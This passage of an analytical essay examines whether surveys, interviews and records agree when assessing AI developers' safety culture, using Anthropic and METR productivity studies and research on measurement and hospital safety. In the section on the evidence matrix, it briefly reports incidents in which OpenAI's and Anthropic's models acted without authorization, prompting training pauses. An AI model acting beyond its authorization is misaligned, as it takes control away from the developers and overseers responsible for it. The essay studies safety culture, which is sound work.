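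The correlations are also imprecise because they cover only nine companies. The lowest in the table, 0.60, has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.90. Using letter grades also hides differences among the lowest scores, since a third of the 54 domain grades are F and each F counts as zero here. Mistral's letter grades average 0.12, but the institute gives it an overall score of 0.33, calculated from the reviewers' average grades before they are rounded to letters. Some of Mistral's Fs must therefore have been above zero before rounding. Using the unrounded domain scores could raise or lower the correlations, and the institute could publish them without revealing any individual reviewer's grade.

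Until it does, nobody should use the Governance and Accountability grade as a separate measure of safety culture. It correlates between 0.89 and 0.95 with the four other domains that depend most on documents, so a high grade may reflect little more than a company's good overall performance.

### The empty cells

The table below sorts the public evidence by the traits and methods of the proposed matrix.

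| Trait | Survey | Interviews | Behavioral indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to raise concerns | AIWI's questions on barriers to speaking up, without results | AIWI's anonymous cases, from people who sought help | Dismissals and non-disparagement agreements, with disputed motives and many blanks |
| Priority of safety over schedule | No results by company | Mills's sources, with two companies combined | Scattered delays, and weaker promises to pause |
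| Learning from incidents | AIWI's questions on how companies evaluate concerns, without results | No common set of interviews | Pauses in training after security incidents, at two companies |

The right-hand column is the fullest, but it lists events rather than rates. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorization. This is evidence of learning, but to score it, we would need to know how many incidents each company had and how many led to a lasting change. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development unilaterally if their models approach certain danger levels. Since all four did much the same thing, the change can't help rank them.

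Who supplied the information matters as much as how it was collected. Nearly everything in the first two columns comes from staff who chose to come forward. In the third, many of the reassuring facts come from the companies and many of the damaging ones from former employees. The columns might therefore disagree because critics and spokespeople give different accounts, rather than because interviews and records differ as methods.

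None of the nine measures has scores for a common set of companies, let alone a common set of teams. The matrix is missing all 36 correlations and all nine reliabilities.

The first correlation anyone could calculate might be between AIWI's survey and the institute's policy ratings. Enough respondents would have to name their employers, and AIWI would have to release averages by company, which would let others make the comparisons it has promised not to make itself. Only five companies appear in both sources, which is too few to establish whether the two agree. The measures also would not be fully independent, because AIWI supported the institute's research on whistleblowing policies.

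## Where staff reports and records have been compared inside AI companies, did they match?

AI companies have compared staff surveys, interviews and records to find out how much AI speeds up their own work. These studies measure productivity, not safety culture, but they are relevant because their participants are the kind of staff a safety culture assessor would question. At Anthropic, staff reports and records have mostly agreed on the direction of the effect but not its size. A trial with developers outside the AI companies measured the same quantity both ways and found that the developers' own estimates were wrong even about the direction.

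### Anthropic's study of its own engineers

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers about their use of its AI model, Claude, and interviewed 53 of them. It also analyzed 200,000 transcripts from its programming tool, Claude Code, dating from February and August of that year. The table shows the results Anthropic (2025) reported for each method. Merged changes are code changes that the company accepted into its codebase.

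| Subject | Survey | Interviews | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Average gain of 50% from using Claude | Many engineers felt much more productive | 67% more merged changes per engineer per day after the engineering staff adopted Claude Code |
| Design and planning | Smallest gains of any task | People kept most design work for themselves, but less so over time | Rose from 1% to 10% of Claude Code use in six months |
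| Delegation | More than half could fully delegate at most 20% of their work | People handed over tasks that were easy to check | Claude Code's longest run of actions without human input rose from 10 to 21 on average |
| Work that nobody would have done otherwise | 27% of the work done with Claude | Examples such as extra tools and small repairs | 9% of Claude Code tasks were small repairs that people usually put off |

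All the interviewees had also taken the survey, so those two columns share a source. The answers were not anonymous, since the first question in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asks for the respondent's name. Anthropic acknowledges that employees may have exaggerated the benefits of their company's product, and that enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. It messaged 207 people directly, and 31% answered. The other 68 respondents came from posts in internal chat channels.

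The three methods agree best on design and planning. Staff said they mostly kept this work for themselves but were starting to hand some of it over, and it made up a small but growing share of the transcripts.

Anthropic says that the 50% productivity gain reported in the survey roughly corroborates the 67% rise in merged changes, but the two figures have different baselines. The 50% is relative to working without Claude, while the 67% is relative to the period before engineers adopted Claude Code, when many of them already used AI in other ways. Respondents put their gain a year earlier at 20%, so by their own account their output rose from 1.2 to 1.5 times what it would have been without AI, an increase of 25%. The gap between 25% and 67% doesn't prove that respondents underestimated the change, because engineers may have started splitting their work into smaller pieces, and the survey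 also included researchers.

The 50% is also imprecise. Respondents chose from bands 20 percentage points wide, and 14% of them picked the open-ended top band, "more than 100%". Counting those answers as 200% instead of 110% would raise the average by about 13 points.

Other matches are weaker than they look. For example, 37% of respondents used Claude every day to build new features, and 37% of the August transcripts involved building new features, but the first is a share of people and the second is a share of sessions. The transcripts also can't confirm the productivity gain, because the way Anthropic sampled them shows how the mix of tasks changed but not whether the total amount of work grew.

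Anthropic could have run a better test by checking whether the teams that reported the largest gains also had the largest rise in merged changes. People were asked for their team on the questionnaire, and Anthropic broke down the transcripts by team. The published comparison uses company-wide averages, and a correlation can't be calculated from one pair of averages. Anthropic does report that people who used Claude more also reported larger gains, but both answers came from the same questionnaire.

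### Fourfold output, eightfold code

The figures were much larger by 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

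Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the real gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. It also suspects that many respondents didn't think carefully about the question, and expects the true gain in March was somewhat lower than fourfold. It still considers the two findings consistent.

Timing explains part of the gap between four and eight. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, notes that code per person was 5.8 times the earlier level in the first quarter, when the poll took place.

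The two figures also measure different things, since coding is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa uses a standard economic model to estimate how much a researcher's total output rises when code output rises by a factor M:

U = M^β

U is the factor by which total output rises, and β is the share of time the researcher spent coding before AI. The formula assumes that AI helps only with code. If β is one half, an eightfold rise in code raises total output by a factor of 2.8. The first-quarter figure of 5.8 gives 2.4, well below the staff's estimate of 4. To close that gap, AI would also have had to raise output on non-coding work by a factor of about 2.8.

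Other adjustments give different results. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote more lines of code per task when they could use AI, by a very uncertain factor of 1.83. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 gives 4.4, which is close to the poll result but still measures the quantity of code. Kwa converts this to research output using a model in which AI speeds up unimportant code the most, and gets about 2. His own central estimate is roughly 2.5, and others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

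The same record can therefore yield 8, 4.4, 2.8 or 2, depending on the adjustment, and someone who already knows the survey result can easily find an adjustment that agrees with it. An assessor of safety culture would have the same freedom when scoring a log of concerns, which is a good reason to fix the scoring rule before looking at the survey.

The survey figure is just as open to interpretation, because, as Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out, "productivity" has several meanings. If employees would need four times as long to redo last week's work without AI, the company may still have gained less than it would from staff who did everything four times as fast, because some of that work may not have been worth doing by hand. Redwood Research guesses, with low confidence, that the gain is equivalent to staff doing everything about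 1.55 times as fast.

### A survey behind a safety decision

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mostly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk.

The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. METR rated this a significant problem, and also doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their work.

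It rated the small sample and the framing as minor problems. Staff read at the start of the survey that their answers were a main input to the company's decision about the model's danger level. The table containing the key question was labeled as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

Five of the 16 employees initially gave an answer other than the lowest one. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly said so, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR expected the company to correct this.

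The follow-ups were in effect short interviews. The interviewers had seen the survey answers and spoke only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk, so the interviews could only lower the estimated risk. METR saw summaries of them and found no reason to suspect strong pressure, but Anthropic could also have questioned a few of the other eleven, who may have misread the question too.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the lack of credible reports of such automation after months of public use. The staff were probably right, but the evidence for that came from these sources rather than from their survey.

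### Answers that agree with one another

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 129 academics and doctoral students. It asked them in three ways how AI affected the value of their work. For example, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed to deliver last month's value without AI, and how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value, while the median answer to a separate question about speed was 3 times.

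The three measures of value correlated moderately with one another. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, this agreement is closer to reliability than to validity, because the questions were similar and each respondent answered them all in one sitting. METR also notes that respondents may have guessed why the questions were repeated and adjusted their answers to fit.

Seven people gave at least two answers of tenfold or more, so they consistently reported enormous gains. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase in value. These are only two cases, picked for their extreme answers, but they show that someone can answer consistently and still be wrong.

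METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR leans toward the explanation that the employees knew about its earlier research on overestimation and corrected for it. They may have overcorrected, or have jobs in which AI helps less.

METR (2026) describes an analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical employees, which suggested that tasks done with the tool would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long without it. The transcripts don't show how long a task would have taken without AI, so a language model had to estimate it. METR treats the results as a soft upper bound on the real gain. Because a number from company records can depend on a guess as much as a survey answer does, these records don't settle whether staff reports and records match.

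### The trial, and what happened to it

METR's employees were probably thinking of a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, which ran from February to June 2025. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, which were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI allowed. They believed that AI had sped them up by about 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR knows of no other study that has compared self-reports with a field experiment on the same people and quantity.

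The slowdown may no longer hold, because the tools have changed. METR (2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the original developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and then struggled to say how long the first task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

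METR has since studied whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, a frontier developer, over 11 weeks in late 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR used employee surveys, about 15 interviews and internal data on models, computing power and staffing. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks.

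METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) may make the fullest use of surveys, interviews and records of any outside study of a frontier developer. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Readers therefore can't check how well the three sources agreed.

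### From speed to speaking up

The 2025 trial shows that people's estimates can be wrong on average, but this doesn't mean the estimates correlate poorly with measurements. If every developer had overestimated AI's help by the same 40 percentage points, their estimates would still have ranked them perfectly from most to least helped. Sixteen developers are too few to test the ranking well, because a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.80.

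A bias that everyone shares would not affect comparisons between teams, though it would distort comparisons with a fixed benchmark such as the Future of Life Institute's 70%. But if METR's employees gave low estimates because of what they had read, comparing their average with another organization's would partly measure differences in what the two groups had read.

There is no good reason to assume that people misjudge safety culture the way the developers misjudged their speed. To estimate a gain from AI, a developer has to imagine doing the task without it, whereas an engineer who raised a concern last month only has to remember whether anyone replied. But an engineer who has never raised one also has to imagine what would happen, and may find it as hard to say whether people can speak up without fear as the developers found it to estimate their productivity.

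An assessor could therefore analyze these two groups' answers separately. It would also help to ask staff what share of their team's logged concerns got a written answer within 30 days, then compare their estimates with the log. Like the trial, this would test reports against a record of the same quantity.

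## When the methods disagree, what should an assessor conclude?

Agreement between methods is evidence only if the methods ought to agree. One objection to the whole approach is that surveys, interviews and records measure different parts of a culture, so a company could do well on one and badly on another even if none of the measures is wrong. It draws on the work of Edgar Schein, an MIT management scholar who divided culture into three levels.

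### Three levels of culture

*Organizational Culture* (Schein, 1983) divides culture into three levels. The top level is visible artifacts, such as documents, office layouts and the way people behave. Outsiders can collect these easily but often can't tell why people act as they do. The middle level is the values people state as reasons for their behavior, which may be rationalizations. The bottom level is the assumptions people take for granted. An assumption starts out as a value, but if acting on it keeps solving a problem, people stop seeing it as a choice. One sign of an assumption is that insiders think you are ignorant or insane for questioning it.

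On this view, records capture artifacts, surveys capture stated values, and interviews capture stated values and perhaps some assumptions. The match is loose, since Schein (1999) treats climate as an artifact, which would put survey results on the same level as records. In *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture* (2014), Schein recommends interviewing groups, because a culture belongs to a group. The paper describes a consultant who asks groups of workers which rules matter, whether it is ever OK to break one, and why. At a New York utility, workers in manholes had stopped wearing safety glasses on a hot day because the glasses steamed up and they couldn't see, a reason that a record of violations would not have included.

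But Schein's model gives a reason to expect some agreement, because the assumptions determine both what people value and what they do. If a team takes it for granted that a failed safety test stops a launch, its members will say so and the records will show stopped launches. The methods should disagree mainly where people state a value without acting on it. Schein's example is that American companies praise teamwork but reward individuals, because they assume only individuals can be held accountable. *Nuclear Safety Culture*, a page on nuclearsafety.info, quotes Schein's advice to look for such inconsistencies, since they lead to the underlying assumptions.

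An assessor can welcome disagreement among the three methods when trying to understand one company, but anyone who combines them into one score needs to explain what that score means when they disagree.

### One cause or a sum of parts?

The answer depends on how the score relates to its components. Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, compares two possibilities. In reflective measurement, one underlying attribute causes all the scores:

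x = λC + e

Here x is a score, C is the culture, λ is the score's loading and e is error. The matrix relies on this idea, with method effects added. In formative measurement, the direction is reversed, and the scores make up the attribute:

C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

The w's are weights, and some versions add a remainder for whatever the components leave out. The standard example is socioeconomic status. People have high status because they are rich or well educated, not the other way around.

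The methods can be expected to agree only if the measurement is reflective, meaning that safety culture causes the results they record. If it is formative, the indicators define safety culture and need not correlate, just as income and education define socioeconomic status whether or not they go together.

A composite safety rating that averages different components using weights chosen by its makers is formative, but readers will probably treat it as reflective, as a measure of something real inside the company. The difference matters when the components disagree. A company that scores 9 on the survey, 5 in interviews and 1 on records gets the same average as one that scores 5 on everything. Edwards compares such totals to a survey question that covers three things but allows only one answer. Sherratt and colleagues say that adding up the components of safety and calling the total a culture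 is a logical fallacy.

Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either, because the method whose scores vary most has the most effect on the average. In an invented example, companies' scores out of 100 have a standard deviation of 3 on the survey, 10 in interviews and 25 on records, and the three sets of scores are uncorrelated. Records then account for 85% of the variance in the average and the survey for about 1%. The assessor can fix this by rescaling all three to the same standard deviation before averaging, but that doesn't make the average any easier to interpret.

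Edwards warns against declaring measures formative after they fail to correlate, because low correlations may just mean that the measures are bad. He rejects formative measurement altogether, though many management researchers use it. A weighted sum seems defensible as a checklist if a regulator decides that staff opinion and conduct should each count for half. But the sum then expresses the regulator's priorities, and agreement or disagreement between its parts is not evidence about its validity.

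### Why good measures can correlate weakly

Two measures that are supposed to reflect the same attribute may correlate only weakly. *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?* (Dang, King and Inzlicht, 2020) reports average correlations between 0 and 0.20 when self-report and behavioral measures are compared for self-control, empathy, risk preference, creativity and emotional intelligence.

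One reason the methods can disagree is that many behavioral tasks are unreliable for ranking people, even if they work well in experiments. In the Stroop task, people name the color in which a word is printed, and nearly everyone is slower when the word "RED" appears in green. This makes the effect easy to reproduce, but people differ too little in how much they slow down for the task to rank them well. A developer's records can have the same problem, for example if nearly every team finishes all the required safety tests before launch.

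The other reason is that the two kinds of measures capture different things. A task measures how well people perform in one artificial situation when they try their best, while a questionnaire records how they say they usually behave. For example, people with manipulative or callous personalities do as well as others on reliable tests of empathy but report less of it, which suggests that they can empathize but are not inclined to. An emergency drill at an AI developer could show that a team handles incidents very well, while its staff truthfully report that nobody has time to look for incidents in an ordinary week. Correcting for unreliability would not remove this disagreement.

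These findings come from individuals in laboratories, so they may understate how well surveys agree with company records, which cover months of ordinary work by whole teams. The typical correlation of 0.26 in the nuclear study is slightly above Dang and colleagues' range. Still, an assessor who finds a correlation of 0.20 between a survey and records shouldn't conclude that one of them is worthless.

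### When disagreement is information

Child psychologists have studied a similar problem for decades, because parents, teachers and children often disagree about a child's mental health. De Los Reyes, Tyrell and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques*, cite two meta-analyses, one of 119 studies and a later one of 341. Both found an average correlation of 0.28 between different informants' reports.

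The child may really behave differently at home and at school, so both reports are right and the disagreement is informative. Or one report may be wrong, for example because a depressed parent notices more problems. De Los Reyes and colleagues call the first case "diverging operations" and the second "compensating operations". To tell them apart, researchers need a different kind of evidence, such as trained observers' ratings. One study that used such ratings found that when only the parent or only the teacher reported disruptive behavior, the child's observed behavior also depended on the setting.

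Another of their examples is weaker. Adolescents in acute care were especially likely to get intensive treatment, including locked-door seclusion, when their parents reported problems that the adolescents did not. But the clinicians may have acted on what the parents told them, so the treatment doesn't show that the parents were right.

De Los Reyes and colleagues conclude that most of the evidence in their field favors treating disagreement as information. This conclusion probably applies best to disagreements between people who see different parts of a company. Schein doubts that an organization has a single set of assumptions about safety, because executives, engineers and operators each have their own. If a developer's researchers say that managers welcome objections and its product engineers say that they don't, both groups may be describing their own meetings accurately. An observer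 could check by attending launch meetings in both groups. When members of the same team give different answers in a survey and in interviews, error is a more likely explanation, because they are describing the same workplace.

### Does a long log mean trust or trouble?

Some disagreements come from the way the assessor codes a record. The number of concerns in a log is the number of problems multiplied by the share of them that people report. A better culture should reduce the problems but increase the share. If a team cuts its problems from 40 to 20 and raises the share it reports from 20% to 80%, its log grows from 8 entries to 16, although the team has improved in both respects.

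Hospital studies have linked frequent event reporting to both better and worse ratings of safety culture. *Safety culture and adverse event reporting in Ghanaian healthcare facilities* found that more frequent reporting went with slightly better scores on most aspects of safety culture, with significant correlations between 0.06 and 0.16. But in *Patient Safety Culture and Its Work-Related Predictors Among Hemodialysis Nurses in Jeddah*, nurses who had reported more than 21 events were less likely to rate the culture highly than those who had reported either none or between 6 and 20. If very short and very long event logs are both bad signs, the correlation between log length and culture scores could be close to zero even though the log is informative.

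In England, regulators have used reporting rates to judge how safe hospitals are. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, compared those rates with a national staff survey and other records:

| Measure | Correlation with a hospital's reporting rate |
|---|---|
| Staff say the hospital encourages reporting | 0.26 |
| Staff get feedback on changes made after incidents | 0.20 |
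| Staff say the hospital punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 |
| Staff saw an incident in the last month | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Death rate, adjusted for patients' risk | −0.01 (not significant) |

Reporting rates seem to be a better measure of how willing staff are to report than of how much goes wrong, although the correlations are all small. Howell and colleagues advise against using these rates to assess safety.

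If an assessor codes a long log as a bad sign, the log's score might correlate −0.30 with the survey, a clear failure of convergent validity. Coding it as a good sign would change the correlation to 0.30, the value in the invented matrix, with the same data. This is another reason to fix the coding rule before seeing the survey results. The AI Safety Index's evidence on leaks could also be read as either a good or a bad sign.

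An independent count of problems can resolve a disagreement between methods. Liston, O'Connor and Ward (2023), in *Exploring Safety Culture in the ICU of a Large Acute Teaching Hospital*, had reviewers read ten randomly chosen patient records from two weeks in February 2022. The reviewers found 16 events that had harmed patients. The intensive care unit's staff had reported only ten events affecting patients in the whole month, so they left at least six of the 16 unreported, even if all their reports concerned those ten patients.

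An outsider could read a random sample of an AI developer's test results and code reviews, list the problems that should have been logged, and calculate what share the team logged. A higher share is clearly better. Without this share, the assessor should leave the number of logged concerns out of the matrix and report it separately.

### Is the gap larger than chance?

Before explaining why a team's scores disagree, the assessor should check whether random error could account for the difference. With the reliabilities in the invented matrix, random error alone would be an unlikely explanation only if the team's survey and record scores differed by at least about 1.9 standard deviations. Only about one team in nine would have a gap that large. For the others, the first step is to collect more data, such as another six months of records.

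For larger gaps, the pattern of scores suggests what to check next. Each of the four patterns below has several possible explanations, and the examples are invented.

### All three are good

If the survey, interviews and records all indicate a good safety culture, the culture may in fact be good. But the three may also share a source, or safety may never have conflicted with a deadline that year. Everyone may also share a mistaken assumption. If the whole company assumes that a model is safe once it has passed the standard tests, staff will honestly say that safety comes first, and the records will show that every team ran every test, even if the tests are out of date.

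An independent count like the one in the intensive care unit is a good check for a shared source, because it doesn't rely on what staff say or choose to log. To find out whether the year was easy, the assessor can list every launch in which a safety test failed shortly before the planned date, and what happened next. If there were none, the assessor doesn't yet know what the company does under pressure. A shared assumption is the hardest to find. Schein thinks finding one takes an insider working with an outsider who asks the right questions, so the assessor could bring in a safety engineer from another industry.

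### Survey and interviews are good, but records are poor

Suppose a team's members say that managers take concerns seriously, but only 30% of the team's logged concerns got an answer within 30 days. Staff may be protecting a manager they like, repeating what the company tells them, or sincerely believing in a value they don't practice. On the other hand, managers may have answered most concerns in person without recording it, or replies may have been waiting for approval from lawyers outside the team.

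The next step is to pick ten concerns with no recorded answer at random and ask the people who raised them what happened. If most of them got a satisfactory answer in conversation, the record is incomplete. If most are still waiting, the good survey score is misleading, at least on this point.

When the poor record consists of broken rules, the assessor should ask the team the consultant's question about why it was OK to break them. Some violations are sensible, like those of the Snorre Alpha crew during the blowout. If a team skips a required test because it duplicates another one, the rule is bad, but if the team's reason is that "the model is basically the same as the last one", it may be making a dangerous assumption.

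### The survey is good, but interviews are poor

Staff at the Norwegian railway rated incident reporting highly in a survey but told interviewers that they didn't report their own mistakes. Broad survey questions can miss such exceptions. But the interviewees may also have been unrepresentative, or the interviewers may have been looking for bad news. Fear of being identified is a less likely explanation, since it would normally make the interviews more positive.

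Liston and colleagues' survey shows how hard it is to judge from a few detailed answers. Of the staff who responded, 98% rated patient safety in the unit as good or better, yet 17 of the 18 who wrote a comment criticized something or asked for a change. The ratings may have concealed real problems, or staff with complaints may have been more likely to comment.

An assessor can separate these explanations by turning what the interviewees said into a specific question and asking everyone in an anonymous survey. If several engineers say they kept a worrying test result to themselves, the question could be "In the past six months, have you decided not to log a safety concern?" If many people say yes, the original survey was too vague, and if almost nobody does, the interviewees were probably unusual. Someone who doesn't know the survey results can also code the transcripts again as a check on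 the interviewers.

### Records are good, but staff are negative

A team may answer 95% of its concerns on time while its members say in both the survey and interviews that it is unsafe to speak up. Managers may be closing tickets quickly without dealing with the concerns, or people may be logging only trivial concerns, which are easy to answer, and keeping quiet about serious ones. But staff may also be angry about something else, such as pay or layoffs, and rate the company low on everything. Or a new manager may have changed the team's climate last month, while the records cover the past year.

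The assessor can use the contrast trait to test whether the anger is general. If the team is just as negative about how promptly the company pays expenses, although the payment records are good, its answers about safety deserve less weight. If the team is negative only about safety, the assessor should read a sample of the answered concerns to see whether the replies addressed the problem, and use an independent count to look for serious problems that never reached the log. If the team logs enough concerns in a month, comparing the latest month's records with earlier ones would show whether something has recently changed.

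### Why no fixed rule is safe

Averaging is more useful than these examples suggest. In the invented matrix, the average of a team's three scores for one trait correlates 0.74 with the trait itself, compared with 0.60 for the survey or interviews alone and 0.50 for the records. The average is therefore the best of the four measures for roughly ranking many teams.

Averaging the scores works badly for the teams whose scores conflict most. If staff are positive and the records are poor, the average will be middling. But the culture is worse than that if staff are covering for their manager, and better if the records are poor only because replies weren't recorded. Because surveys and interviews both measure what employees are willing to say, the average also gives that twice the weight of what the company did. De Los Reyes and colleagues report that, in tests against observed behavior, methods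 of combining reports that use disagreement do better than methods that treat it as error. The National Academies likewise quote advice to go beyond numerical averages when interpreting a survey.

Always trusting the records is risky, even though conduct seems harder to fake than opinion. Records are the noisiest of the three measures in the invented matrix, the company being assessed usually writes them, and they leave out whatever people were afraid to log. If a developer knows in advance that assessors will always side with the records, its managers have a reason to close tickets quickly and discourage awkward entries, so the rule could make the records less trustworthy over time.

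The assessor should publish the three scores side by side, along with the results of any checks, and say when a disagreement remains unexplained. If a regulator has to act before anyone can explain it, I would treat the worst score as a reason to investigate but not as a verdict, because an unnecessary investigation would take up a few weeks of a company's time, while a missed problem could harm many people outside the company.
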